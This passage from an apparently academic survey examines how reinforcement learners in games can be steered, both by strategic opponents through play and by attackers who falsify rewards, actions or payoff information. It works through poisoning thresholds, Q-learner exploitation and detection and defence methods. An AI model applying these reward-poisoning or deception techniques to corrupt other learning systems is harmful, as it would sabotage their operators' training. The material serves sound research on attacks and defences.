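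Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that when firms choose only how fast their programs learn, the incentives depend on whether undercutting gains more against a high-price rival or a low-price one. If it gains more against a high-price rival, each firm always wants a faster program. If it gains more against a low-price rival, and the payoffs meet further conditions, there is an equilibrium in which both firms choose moderate speeds and high prices last longer. They conclude that although the programs will eventually reach the competitive price, regulators cannot rely on this.

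### A defender with several states

In *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025) later applied the approach to games in which the situation changes from round to round. They simulate a network of three connected assets, such as servers. In each round, an attacker targets one asset or does nothing, and a defender protects one or does nothing. The attacker breaks into computers but does not falsify the defender's rewards, so it is a strategic player in the terms used here.

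The assets depend on one another, which affects their value and security. By the paper's formulas, the three assets are worth 11, 7 and 22 to the attacker when none of them is compromised. An attack on an unprotected asset succeeds with probability 0.40 to 0.46, depending on the asset, and protection reduces this to between 0.20 and 0.26. The defender uses ordinary Q-learning, including the discounted value of the next state. The attacker knows the game and the algorithm, tracks the defender's Q-table and uses it to plan attacks.

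The Q-table has 36 entries, one for each of four actions in nine states, including a final state. With only two intervals per entry, a grid would have nearly 69 billion points. The attacker therefore uses a neural network to estimate V from the Q-table. The researchers train the network in 50 stages, each adding one round of look-ahead and using five million samples.

The attacker earned considerably more against the Q-learning defender than a Q-learning attacker did. An attacker whose network had three hidden layers did better than one whose network had none, and both did better than an attacker that knew the Q-table but maximised only its immediate reward. The attacker therefore benefits from planning how to change the defender's probabilities as well as from knowing them.

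When the defender explored more, the strategic attacker's advantage over the Q-learning attacker shrank. Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues interpret this as reduced vulnerability, but both attackers' rewards rose. A defender that acts more randomly is harder to steer, but it protects the wrong asset more often. So more exploration is a doubtful defence, at least in this network.

They extend the earlier error limit to this setting, where it is even weaker. With γ = 0.95 and a temperature of 1, it gives the attacker no information unless every possible Q-table lies within about two millionths of a sampled one. The proof also relies on the one-state result that an update never increases the total difference between two sets of Q-values. With several states, an update can increase that difference, because the learner carries part of a difference in the next state's entries over to the current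 state's. The limit would therefore need a larger constant.

### Which strategies can a player reach?

A player might want to bring a learner to a particular mixed strategy, whatever the player earns along the way. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, ask when this is possible. Their learner adds up what every action would have earned so far, including actions it did not take. It then chooses the mixed strategy that maximizes the expected total minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. Exponential weights is one example. Their model uses continuous time, and the learner always gives every action a positive probability.

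They prove that a player can steer one such learner from any of these strategies to any other exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The player has a mixed strategy that uses all of its actions and makes the learner indifferent between all of its own.
2. The player's actions can change the differences between the learner's totals in n − 1 independent directions, where n is the number of the learner's actions.

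When the player uses the strategy in the first condition, the totals all grow at the same rate and the learner's strategy doesn't change. The player's strategy uses every action, so the player can push the learner's strategy either way by playing any action slightly more or less often. The second condition ensures that these pushes cover every direction.

Rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions, since the player makes the learner indifferent by playing each move with equal probability. Zhang, Du and Dong then change one number, so that the learner earns 3 instead of 0 when both sides play scissors. The player can now make the learner indifferent only by playing rock two thirds of the time, scissors one third and paper never, which violates the first condition. Against rock or scissors, the learner's rock earns as much as the average of its paper and scissors, and against paper it earns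 1.5 less, so the player can never make rock earn more than that average.

In the pricing game, the high price is dominated, so no mixture makes the program indifferent. If the program belongs to this family, its rival can only choose how fast the program abandons the high price. The rival could hold a Q-learner at the high price, because a Q-learner does not see what the low price would have earned. In the leader and follower game, a coin toss makes the follower indifferent, and the leader can steer it to any mixture of left and right.

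Zhang, Du and Dong give sufficient but not necessary conditions for steering several learners. In one example, a player with three actions steers three learners with two actions each, although its mixed strategy has only two independent probabilities. It leads the first two learners around a loop and back to where they started, which leaves the third in a new place. A driver uses the same principle to move a car sideways into a parking space by combining forward and backward movements.

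The theorem does not account for how long the steering takes or how much payoff the player gives up. A strategy may be reachable only through a long series of moves that earn the player very little, and Arslantas and colleagues' strategic player would then have no reason to steer toward it.

### Players who know less

These studies all assume that the player knows the learner's payoffs and how the learner updates. Arslantas and colleagues suggest further research on players with fewer capabilities, and it is not obvious how much of the gains such players would keep.

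Some gaps in the player's knowledge of the learner would matter less than others. If the player starts with a wrong value for one of the learner's entries, the error shrinks by 5 per cent each time the learner takes that action, assuming a step size of 0.05. After the learner has taken it 45 times, less than a tenth of the error is left. But the error hardly shrinks for an action that the learner avoids, and that action's entry determines how far the player can push the learner. If the player has the wrong step size, its estimates keep picking up new errors. At a temperature of 0.01, an error of a few hundredths can make the player expect the wrong action. In a real market, a rival would usually see a program's prices but not its profits, which also vary with demand, so it could not reconstruct the Q-values exactly.

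A player can instead learn by trial and error how to steer an opponent. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022)* treats each complete episode of a game as one step of a larger game, in which the player observes both sides' current policies and chooses its own policy for the next episode. In the experiments, this player exploited naive learners almost optimally, without access to their learning algorithms. But it has to see the opponent's policy, and this kind of training generally takes many practice games. The rival in Rocher and colleagues' study managed without seeing its opponents' policies, but only against programs that had stopped learning. A shop facing a program that is still learning would have to discover the program's rule while the shop's experiments were changing the program's behaviour.

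## Cases in between: payoffs changed inside a game

Some studies combine reward falsification with manipulation through play. The cases below begin with an attacker who has no control over payoffs, move to people who falsify the payoffs of their own programs and a third party who pays the players, and end with an attacker who can rewrite what several learners receive.

### An attacker who controls another agent

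In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) consider a victim that shares its environment with a second agent, its peer. During the victim's training, the attacker replaces the peer's fixed default policy with another fixed policy, and the victim learns a best response to it. Every reward the victim receives is genuine. The attacker wants the victim to adopt a target policy while changing the peer's behaviour as little as possible. Because the victim may adopt any policy within ε of the best one, the target has to beat every alternative by at least ε.

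In the simplest example, the peer plays a or b, and the victim plays a, plays b or does nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and r for doing nothing. The peer plays a by default, so the victim normally learns a, but the attacker wants it to do nothing. If the peer plays a with probability p, the victim earns an average of p from a and 1 − p from b. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the attack can work only if r ≥ 0.5 + ε. With r = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, the peer must play each action between 45 and 55 per cent of the time, so the smallest sufficient change is to play b in 45 per cent of rounds. With r = 0.4, nothing the peer does will work. An attacker who could falsify rewards would only have to report 1 + ε for doing nothing.

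For the same reason, a peer with a fixed policy cannot teach a best-responding learner to play a dominated action. The high price is dominated in the pricing game, so no fixed mixture of the rival's prices can teach a best-responding program to charge it. The rival in the first section kept a Q-learner at the high price by varying its own moves as the learner's estimates changed.

When the environment has several states, even deciding whether a suitable peer policy exists is NP-hard. Mohammadi and colleagues prove this by turning logical formulas into environments where the attack is possible exactly when the formula can be made true. A given peer policy is easy to check if the victim visits every state whatever the two agents do, because the attacker then only has to compare the target policy with those that differ from it in a single state. Finding a peer policy is harder because it affects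 both what the victim earns in each state and how often the victim gets there, and the victim's score multiplies the two. If the peer cannot influence the transitions, it affects only what the victim earns in each state, and the attacker can solve the problem efficiently.

For the general case, Mohammadi and colleagues propose a search that treats the visiting frequencies as fixed, solves the resulting easier problem, changes the peer's policy slightly and recalculates the frequencies. They tested it on a simulated warehouse, where the victim decides how much stock to buy and the peer creates demand for up to nine items. By default, the peer chose every level of demand equally often, and the attacker wanted the victim to restock to seven items. The search found less conspicuous attacks than a simple rule that fixed the peer's choice at seven. The attack became harder if the victim accepted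 worse policies, or if the peer followed the attacker's policy only some of the time.

### Falsifying the payoffs of one's own agent

Advertisers often bid for space through automated agents, and each advertiser must tell its agent what it wants. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, ask whether users of such agents should tell the truth. Each user reports payoffs to an agent, the agents play many rounds using no-regret algorithms, and each user earns the average of its true payoffs. A user can falsify only the payoffs it reports to its own agent. They study games in which the average play of any no-regret agents approaches a single equilibrium, so that users can predict the effect of a report.

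Lying to an agent that is trying to help seems pointless, since a truthful agent will learn a good response to whatever the others do. But the others also respond to the agent. In the leader and follower game from the first section, top dominates bottom, so a truthful leader's agent learns top and the leader earns 2. Now suppose the leader's user reports a payoff of 5 instead of 1 for bottom against left. Top no longer dominates in the reported game, whose only equilibrium is mixed:

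- The leader's agent plays top half the time, which makes the follower indifferent between left and right.
- The follower plays left a quarter of the time, which makes the leader's agent indifferent under its false payoffs.

The leader's true payoff averages 3.5 when its agent plays top, 2.5 when it plays bottom, and 3 overall. If the user reports 101 instead of 5, the follower plays left only 1 per cent of the time and the leader earns 3.48, just below its Stackelberg value of 3.5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's own example, the user's payoff also rises, from 2 towards 3.5, as the report becomes more extreme.

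The false payoffs act as a commitment because they make the agent keep playing a mixture that it would abandon if given the true ones. A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves a single outcome. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that misreporting payoffs is beneficial in every such game where some player's Stackelberg value exceeds its payoff in that outcome, provided the range of possible reports is wide enough.

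The follower's user can lie too. The follower averages only 0.5 against the leader's coin toss, compared with 1 if both users are truthful. If its user reports a payoff of 9 instead of 1 for left against top, the leader's agent has to play bottom 90 per cent of the time to keep the follower's agent indifferent. With the leader's report still at 101, the leader earns about 3.08 and the follower about 0.89. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, by contrast, both users do better than if both had told the truth.

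Competition between producers can have the opposite result. In a Cournot game, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The next table gives Kolumbus and Nisan's example, scaled up to avoid fractions. The price is 120 minus total output, and each firm's true cost is 60 per unit.

| Reported costs (firm 1, firm 2) | Output | Price | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
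| 60, 60 | 20, 20 | 80 | 400, 400 |
| 45, 60 | 30, 15 | 75 | 450, 225 |
| 48, 48 | 24, 24 | 72 | 288, 288 |

If firm 1 alone understates its cost, its agent produces more than it should at that price. Firm 2's agent responds by cutting output, and firm 1 gains more from that cut than it loses by overproducing. But firm 2 has the same incentive, and once each firm's report is the best reply to the other's, both earn less than if they had reported truthfully, and their customers pay a lower price. When the firms' costs differ enough, the firm with the lower cost can sometimes raise its profit by understating its cost so far that the other stops producing.

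In games like matching pennies, where the players want opposite things, the gains from lying cancel out when both users lie. Kolumbus and Nisan change one of each player's payoffs, to 2 for the first player and 3 for the second, so that the players average 1/5 and 1/3 if both users are truthful. If the first user reports 1 instead of 2, that user's agent keeps the same mixture of actions, because the mixture depends on the opponent's payoffs. But the opponent's agent now plays the action that the first user prefers 50 per cent of the time instead of 40, and the first user's average rises to 1/3. When both users choose their best reports, their averages return to 1/5 and 1/3. In a strictly zero-sum game, even a user who lies alone gains nothing against a no-regret agent.

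To choose a profitable report, a user has to predict the equilibrium of the reported game, which requires much the same knowledge of the opponent's payoffs as strategic play. But the user needs to act only once, before the first round.

### Payments on top of the true payoffs

A third party can also change the payoffs openly. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches no-regret learners play and can pay but not fine them. The mediator knows the game and an upper limit on the players' regret, and wants them to play a particular Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The players receive the payments, so their rewards are not falsified.

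No fixed total budget is enough to steer the players if the game goes on long enough. Suppose two players have settled on one way of coordinating, and the mediator wants them to switch to another that is better for both. The mediator can offer payments that make the current choice unattractive for a round, but if the players respond, it has to pay out more than half a unit in that round. With a budget of B, it can do this fewer than 2B times. No-regret players can return to their old choice in all other rounds, because the regret from a fixed number of rounds becomes negligible as the game gets longer.

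A total that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is enough. If the game's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the mediator can pay each player who chooses its target action

- α if all the others also choose theirs, and
- 1 + α if at least one of the others does not.

In the target equilibrium, a player's target action is already a best response, and the extra α makes it strictly better than the alternatives. If another player departs from the target, the payment of 1 + α outweighs anything the player could have gained by departing too. The target action is therefore better by at least α whatever the others do. If each of n players has a total regret of at most R, they can depart from the target at most nR/α times between them. The mediator pays the larger amount only in those rounds, so its average payment to each player over T rounds is at most about

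α + nR/(αT)

A small α reduces the first term but allows the players to depart more often, which increases the second. The best compromise is α = √(nR/T), which gives an average payment of about 2√(nR/T). If regret grows with the square root of T, the average payment shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4).

The limit on the average payment falls slowly. With the constants in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, two players and a regret of √T (on a scale where payoffs and payments together lie between 0 and 1), the limit for each player is 0.57 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.057 over 100 million. The limit on the total grows from about 5,700 to 5.7 million, so the payments are "small" only compared with the length of play. These are worst-case figures, and smaller payments may be enough to persuade the players.

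The payments can shrink only because the target is an equilibrium, so players who reach it have no reason to leave. In the pricing game, a program that charges the high price can always earn 1 more by undercutting. A mediator who wanted both programs to charge the high price would therefore have to pay each of them at least 1 a day forever.

Payments alone also fail when the target requires players to randomise. Zhang and colleagues use a game in which two players each earn 1 if their actions match and −1 if they do not. The mediator wants both players to toss a coin, but they would rather match every time, and only payments that never become small can stop them from settling on matching actions. If the mediator can also privately recommend an action to each player in each round, following the recommendation becomes the target. The same payments then work for randomised equilibria and for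 many forms of correlated play.

In games where players move in turn, the mediator may see only the moves they actually make. A fixed cap on each payment is then too restrictive in some games. In one n-player game, chance usually picks a single player, who earns 0.5 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag. With probability 1/(n + 1), all the players instead move in turn, and each earns 1 if everyone hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows which situation they are in. If everyone is hunting hare, a player who switches to stag loses 0.5/(n + 1) on average. To offset this loss without also paying players once everyone hunts stag, the mediator can pay only when all the players move in turn, that player goes first and hunts stag, and the next player hunts hare. This happens with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), so the payment must be at least n/2, or 50 units for 100 players.

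Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the length of the game, T. The largest payment then grows in proportion to T^(1/8), and the average payment shrinks at the same rate.

### Falsifying the rewards or actions of several learners

Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, place an attacker between a group of learners and their environment. The attacker can change the learners' actions before they take effect and the rewards before the learners receive them. It wants the learners to adopt a target policy while keeping the total amount it changes growing more slowly than the number of steps, so it must mostly leave them alone when they follow that policy.

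Changing actions alone is sometimes not enough. In one example, two learners each earn 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if neither does. The attacker wants both to defect, which is the worst outcome in the game. It can substitute other actions when a learner cooperates, but no substitute will earn either learner less than 0.1. To make joint defection look better, it would have to keep replacing it with something more rewarding, so the number of replacements would grow in proportion to the length of play. An attacker who can falsify rewards can avoid this problem by reporting 0 to any learner that cooperates.

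Changing rewards alone can fail in games with more than one step if the false rewards must stay between 0 and 1. In Liu and Lai's two-step example, if both learners defect in the first step, they have a 90 per cent chance of reaching a bad state, where joint defection earns 0.1, and a 10 per cent chance of reaching a good one, where it earns 0.9. If either cooperates, the chances are reversed. The attacker wants both learners to defect in both steps, which earns each of them 0.2 in the first and an average of 0.18 in the second, or 0.38 in total. A learner that cooperates in the first step can expect 0.82 in the second, even if the attacker reports 0 for the first. The attacker can take away one step's reward but not the learner's better position in the next, as in Rangi and co-authors' two-state example.

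Liu and Lai show that Rangi and co-authors' combined attack, which replaces each unwanted action with the target action and reports a reward of 0, also works against several learners. One learner's mistakes do not affect the others, because the environment always receives the target actions. The attacker gets the behaviour it wants from the first step, and learning only reduces how often the attacker has to intervene. If each learner's regret is at most R and the smallest true reward for a target action is r, then m learners together choose unwanted actions at most mR/r times on average. With two learners, a regret of at most 100 each and a smallest reward of 0.1, the limit is 2,000 times.

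Liu and Lai simulated ten million episodes of the two-step game. The total tampering grew more and more slowly under the combined attack, but in proportion to the number of episodes under the action-only and reward-only attacks. When they changed the target behavior to cooperating in the first step and in the bad state, and defecting only in the good state, all three attacks succeeded, and the total tampering under each grew more and more slowly.

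The combined attack requires no knowledge of the environment if the attacker already has a target policy. An attacker that knows only its own rewards must first find a good target policy. In Liu and Lai's version, the attacker does this by controlling every action for an initial period, trying out policies and reporting a reward of 1 to every learner. In a million episodes of training, this period would last about 10,000 episodes.

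*Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an attacker who falsifies stored data can waste effort if they treat each learner separately. In the paper's example game, the attacker wants both learners to choose action 1.

| | Second learner: action 1 | Second learner: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First learner: action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First learner: action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

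Action 1 already dominates for both learners, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. But if the attacker looks at the first learner's data without the second learner's actions, it sees that action 1 sometimes earned only 1 and action 2 sometimes earned 2. A method designed for single learners would therefore change at least one reward for each learner.

### False beliefs about an opponent's payoffs

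A player that knows its own payoffs perfectly can still be wrong about its opponent's. In *Inception*, McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a player who attacks another by spreading false information about its own payoffs. The victim uses this information to predict the attacker's moves.

| | Attacker: left | Attacker: right |
|---|---|---|
| Victim: up | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Victim: down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

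If the victim knows these payoffs, it expects the attacker to play left, so it plays down and the attacker earns 0. If the attacker can convince the victim that playing right would earn the attacker more, the victim plays up. The attacker then plays left and earns 5, while the victim earns 0 instead of 1.

Finding a good lie can be much easier than finding a good policy for the peer that Mohammadi and co-authors study, because the attacker does not have to act on what it announces. McMahan and colleagues consider lies that make one of the attacker's actions appear dominant in each state. A rational victim will then expect that action, so the attacker only has to decide which action to feign. Starting from the last step of the game and working backwards, the attacker tries each possible action in each state, works out the victim's best response and its own best real move, and keeps the combination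 that is best for it. This takes time polynomial in the size of the game. The method does not search for more complicated lies, which might earn the attacker more.

The victim's true payoffs still limit the attacker's power. False information about a rival's profits would not make a rational pricing program charge the dominated high price. The lie may also work only briefly. McMahan and colleagues' victim plans its policy from the false payoffs and does not revise its beliefs. But a learner that repeatedly received 0 from playing up could discover that down gives a higher payoff, without knowing anything about the attacker's motives.

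A victim that trusts nothing it hears can play its security strategy, which in this game is a coin toss between up and down. It then averages 0.5 whatever the attacker does, which is better than being deceived but half what it would earn if it knew the attacker's true payoffs. The attacker still gains from the victim's uncertainty, because it can play left and average 2.5.

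## What changes when rewards cannot be falsified

Arslantas and colleagues name two differences between their work and reward poisoning. First, a game's structure "constrains the players' impact on each other". Second, research on poisoning usually assumes a "highly competitive (e.g., zero-sum)" setting, while their work allows any payoffs. They do not specify the constraint on the players' impact, but the payoff table determines it exactly.

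### An opponent's move as a change to the reward

Choose one of the opponent's moves, a₀, as a baseline. If the opponent plays a and the learner plays b, the learner's payoff is

u(a, b) = u(a₀, b) + d(a, b)

where d(a, b) is the amount the opponent has added by playing a instead of a₀. An attacker who falsifies rewards also adds a number to the learner's payoff, so the two can be compared directly. The following prisoner's dilemma lists the learner's payoff first.

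| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Learner defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

With the opponent's defection as the baseline, the learner gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the opponent cooperates instead, it raises these payoffs by 3 and 4, respectively. The opponent has only these two options, because it has only two moves. An attacker with bound Δ can add any number between −Δ and Δ.

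The opponent also has to change both payoffs together, whereas an attacker who falsifies rewards can raise one and lower the other. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, the learner earns 3p on average by cooperating and 1 + 4p by defecting. Defecting always earns 1 + p more, so no mixture of the opponent's moves can make cooperation the better action.

An opponent in a game chooses its move before it sees the learner's action, whereas the attacker that Zhang and colleagues study sees the action and the true reward first. If the opponent could also see the learner's action first, it could defect every time the learner defected and just under two thirds of the time when the learner cooperated. The learner would then earn slightly more than 1 on average by cooperating and exactly 1 by defecting, so it would learn to cooperate. The opponent would average almost 4.33 without falsifying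 any payoffs.

Finally, each move the opponent makes also affects its own payoff. If the learner cooperates, the opponent gives up 2 by cooperating too. An attacker outside the game has no payoff in the table to give up.

### One game, manipulated with and without falsification

Suppose the opponent always defects and an attacker with Δ = 0.6 reports false rewards of 0.6 for cooperating and 0.4 for defecting. A learner that tries both actions often enough will end up cooperating in nearly every round and actually earning 0 each time. The attack works for any Δ above 0.5 and fails for any Δ below 0.5, which is too small to close the gap of 1 between the true rewards. Zhang and co-authors found that the thresholds for certain failure and certain success were far apart on their chain of states, but here they are the same because the learner considers only the current round.

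An opponent that can't falsify rewards will find it hard to make a no-regret learner cooperate often. Whatever the opponent does, the learner earns at least 1 less in a round by cooperating than by defecting, so the number of rounds in which it cooperates can't exceed its total regret. For exponential weights, Hartline's bound, scaled to payoffs between 0 and 5, limits cooperation to about 833 rounds in 10,000 on average, and 8,326 in a million. Over a million rounds, the opponent's average payoff is at most about 1.03 per round.

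If the learner sees what both actions would have earned, changing the order of its moves does not help the opponent. After the opponent has cooperated c times and defected d times, the learner's total for defecting exceeds its total for cooperating by 2c + d, which is at least the number of rounds played.

A Q-learner can do much worse. Suppose its estimates start at 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, its step size is 0.1, and it always takes the action with the larger estimate. The opponent defects whenever doing so will leave the estimate for cooperating above 1, and otherwise cooperates. Play settles into a 13-round cycle in which the learner always cooperates and the opponent defects 8 times. With smaller step sizes, the opponent can defect in closer to two thirds of the rounds, which brings its average payoff close to 4.33 and the learner's close to 1.

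| Learner | Manipulation | Learner's true average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Opponent always defects | About 1 | About 1 |
| Q-learner, step size 0.1 | Opponent times its defections | 1.15 | 4.23 |
| Either | Opponent always defects and an attacker falsifies rewards | About 0 | About 5 |

As in the pricing game, the Q-learner never corrects its estimate for the action it avoids. It is also completely predictable, so an opponent can do as well as one that sees the learner's action before moving, and can come close to the same 4.33. The no-regret algorithm Exp3 is harder to exploit because it keeps trying both actions and gives more weight to the payoffs of actions it rarely takes.

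### Is a game just a restricted form of falsification?

One could object that a strategic player is just an attacker with fewer options. Both treat the learner as a system to control, and their control problems look similar.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Arslantas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State of the control problem | Learner's state, action and next state, true reward, Q-table | Learner's Q-values |
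| What the manipulator chooses | A number between −Δ and Δ | One of its moves |
| When it chooses | After the learner acts | At the same time as the learner |
| What the learner receives | True reward plus the chosen number | Payoff from the table |
| What the manipulator wants | As few steps as possible with the wrong preferences | As much discounted payoff of its own as possible |

The objection holds for the learner's estimates. An attacker with a Δ of at least 4 can imitate any opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. While the real opponent defects in every round, the attacker follows a script of imaginary moves. Whenever the script calls for cooperation, the attacker adds 3 to the learner's reward if the learner cooperated and 4 if it defected. The Q-values then follow the same sequence as they would against a real opponent playing the script, so nothing in the learner's calculations distinguishes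 the two cases.

The reverse is impossible. No opponent can make defecting pay 0.4, since the lowest payoff for defecting in the table is 1.

But the objection leaves out what the learner actually earns, so a restricted set of changes is only part of the difference. When the attacker imitates the 13-round cycle, the Q-learner receives reports that average 1.15 but earns 0, whereas it really earns the 1.15 when a real opponent plays the cycle. A player who wants to keep the learner cooperating has to reward it with real payoffs, which the learner keeps.

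### Guarantees for true payoffs and for reported ones

A no-regret guarantee applies to the payoffs the learner receives. In a game these are its true payoffs, but under falsification they are only the reported ones.

Suppose again that the opponent always defects. The attacker now reports −0.5 instead of 1 whenever the learner defects, and leaves the reward for cooperating at 0. Each defection then adds 0.5 to the learner's regret in the reported payoffs, so if that regret is at most R, the learner defects at most 2R times. The attacker changes the reward only in those rounds, by 1.5 each time, so the total falsification is at most 3R. R grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the falsification does too. Meanwhile, the learner's true regret grows by 1 in almost every round.

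Quickly correcting what look like mistakes kept the learner from cooperating in the game. When an attacker falsifies the rewards, the same quick correction keeps the learner from defecting, and the faster it is, the less the attacker has to falsify.

Bandits are learning problems with a single state, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) shows that if the learner's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the total falsification needed to steer it also grows only logarithmically, so each hundredfold increase in rounds adds the same amount of falsification. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) applies the idea to learners that choose actions based on each user's features, such as recommendation systems. The attacker can make any no-regret algorithm choose from a set of target actions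 in almost every round.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), the true rewards need not follow any fixed distribution. The attack works against every no-regret algorithm for this setting, and the total change it makes to the rewards again grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The paper also proves that an attacker who does not know which algorithm it faces cannot make this total grow any more slowly.

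In a game, the no-regret guarantee limits how low the learner's true average reward can fall. The frequencies of the opponent's past moves form a mixed strategy, whatever order the moves came in. Against that mixture, the learner's best single action earns at least as much as its security strategy, and so at least its security value. A no-regret learner's average reward is below this by at most its regret per round. In the prisoner's dilemma the security value is 1, so exponential weights averages at least 0.99 over a million rounds, whereas with falsified rewards it can average close to 0.

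The learner's guaranteed payoff may be low. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) cites the result of Braverman and co-authors that an auctioneer can take the entire value of the goods from a buyer who uses certain low-regret algorithms. A buyer who can always bid nothing has a security value of 0, so leaving it with nothing is consistent with the guarantee.

A Q-learner lacks even this protection. If the learner in the example had started with an estimate of 0 for defecting, the opponent could defect in every round. The learner's estimate for cooperating would shrink towards 0 but never reach it, so a learner that never experiments would always cooperate and earn nothing. It would do as badly as under falsification, even though all its rewards would be genuine. Occasional experiments would fix this, because the learner would find that defecting earns 1.

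### Why small-Δ certificates do not carry over

Huang and Zhu prove that sufficiently small falsifications cannot install a target policy, as do Zhang and colleagues. To apply such a certificate to a game, an operator would set Δ to the most that any of the opponent's moves can change the learner's reward. In the prisoner's dilemma that is 4, measured from a baseline of defection, but the certificate covers only changes below 0.5.

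Choosing another baseline does not help. If the opponent normally cooperates with probability p, defecting earns the learner 1 + p more on average than cooperating, so the certificate covers changes of up to (1 + p)/2, which is never more than 1. But the learner's payoff for defecting is 5 against one move and 1 against the other, so at least one of these payoffs must differ from the baseline by 2 or more. The opponent can cause a change of 2 with an ordinary move in the game, whereas a falsification of that size might look suspicious on a payment record.

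If the worst payoff from one action is higher than the best payoff from every other action, no sequence of moves by the opponent can make a one-state Q-learner rank another action above it for long, provided the learner tries every action often enough for its initial estimates to fade. For example, if the payoff for defecting against a defector were 4 instead of 1, defecting would always yield at least 4 and cooperating at most 3, so the opponent could not keep the learner cooperating. In the original game, defecting is the dominant action, but its worst payoff is 1 and the best payoff from cooperating is 3, so an opponent can exploit the overlap between the two ranges.

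### What manipulation costs, and what the manipulator must know

In studies of falsification, the researcher decides how much to penalize an attack. A strategic player instead gives up whatever it could have earned by playing differently, and the payoff table determines that amount.

When an opponent can influence the learner's rewards only through its own play, manipulation can be unprofitable even when it is possible. If the Q-learner's estimate for cooperating is close to 1, the opponent has to cooperate to keep the learner from switching, and so accept 3 instead of 5. In return, it gets at most 5 instead of 1 in every later round. With a discount factor γ, that gain is worth at most 4γ/(1 − γ), which is less than the 2 it gives up if γ is below 1/3. An opponent that impatient would defect to get the 5 and lose the learner's cooperation.

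The attacker can also succeed with less information. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* includes an attack that subtracts the same amount from the reward for every action except the target, without using the true average rewards. The amount only has to exceed the gaps between those averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, any amount above 1 is enough if the opponent always defects.

A player who cannot falsify rewards has no move that works on every learner, because the effect of each move depends on the learner's payoffs. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) points out that a player who does not know these payoffs may first have to steer the learner into revealing its best responses.

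### Signs of manipulation

Falsification leaves a discrepancy between the reported payoff and the true one. In a game with a known payoff table, this can be easy to find. No outcome in the prisoner's dilemma pays 0.6, so the first report of 0.6 would reveal the attack. A more careful attacker could report only payoffs from the table, such as 3 for slightly more than a third of the learner's cooperations and 0 for the rest. To detect this, the operator would need a separate record of the opponent's moves, which would show defections in rounds where the learner supposedly earned 3.

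An opponent who manipulates the learner through play leaves no mismatch between payoffs and moves, but the operator can look at the learner's regret instead. In the 13-round cycle, the Q-learner earns 15, while defecting against the same moves would have earned it 33. This regret of 18 is a clear sign that the learner is doing something wrong, but it doesn't measure how much the learner could gain by defecting. An opponent who saw the learner start to defect would probably defect too, and the learner would then earn 13.

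Regret calculated from reported payoffs is useless against falsification. If the reported payoffs are 0.6 for cooperating and 0.4 for defecting, a learner that always cooperates appears to have made the best possible choice.

### Defences

Authentication and spot checks protect against falsified rewards, but not against an opponent whose moves produce genuine payoffs. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) starts from the known result that no algorithm for bandits with random rewards can withstand an attacker who can falsify rewards without limit. It therefore lets the learner, in any round, check the true reward of the action it has just taken, and aims to keep regret low with as few checks as possible.

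In the falsified prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent always defects and payoffs have no random component, two checks would be enough to reveal the true payoffs of 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A Q-learner manipulated by a real opponent could check every round and learn nothing, because each check would show the reward it had already received.

A better learning rule helps a learner resist manipulation through play in a game, as Deng and colleagues' limits for no-regret and no-swap-regret learners show. Neither kind of algorithm helps against falsified rewards, because both would be minimising regret calculated from the false payoffs.

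*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* goes further and treats the choice of algorithm as a commitment. The learner knows only the distribution from which the opponent's payoffs are drawn. The opponent knows the algorithm and plays the sequence of moves that maximizes its own payoff. The learner therefore chooses the algorithm that will do best once opponents respond to it, as a Stackelberg leader does when choosing a strategy.

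Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, shows how much a player can gain from commitment. An opponent that always cooperates with it earns 3 a round. One that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 2.5 a round, and one that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. In a long game, the best reply is to cooperate until the last round, and both sides earn about 3 a round. Tit-for-tat is also safe, because its total payoff can never be more than 1 below what the security value guarantees. But it has a regret of about 2 a round against a cooperator, since defecting would have earned 5 each time, so a no-regret learner has to give up mutual cooperation.

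This defence works because the opponent has something to lose. An attacker outside the game loses nothing when the learner retaliates against the opponent. Tit-for-tat would withstand false rewards too, but only because it doesn't use rewards. To choose it, someone must already know what kind of game the learner is in.

### Is reward poisoning mostly zero-sum?

The other difference Arslantas and colleagues name is less convincing. In a zero-sum setting, the attacker gains exactly what the learner loses. Some attackers come close to this, such as those in Xu and co-authors' study, who only want a deep learner to perform badly.

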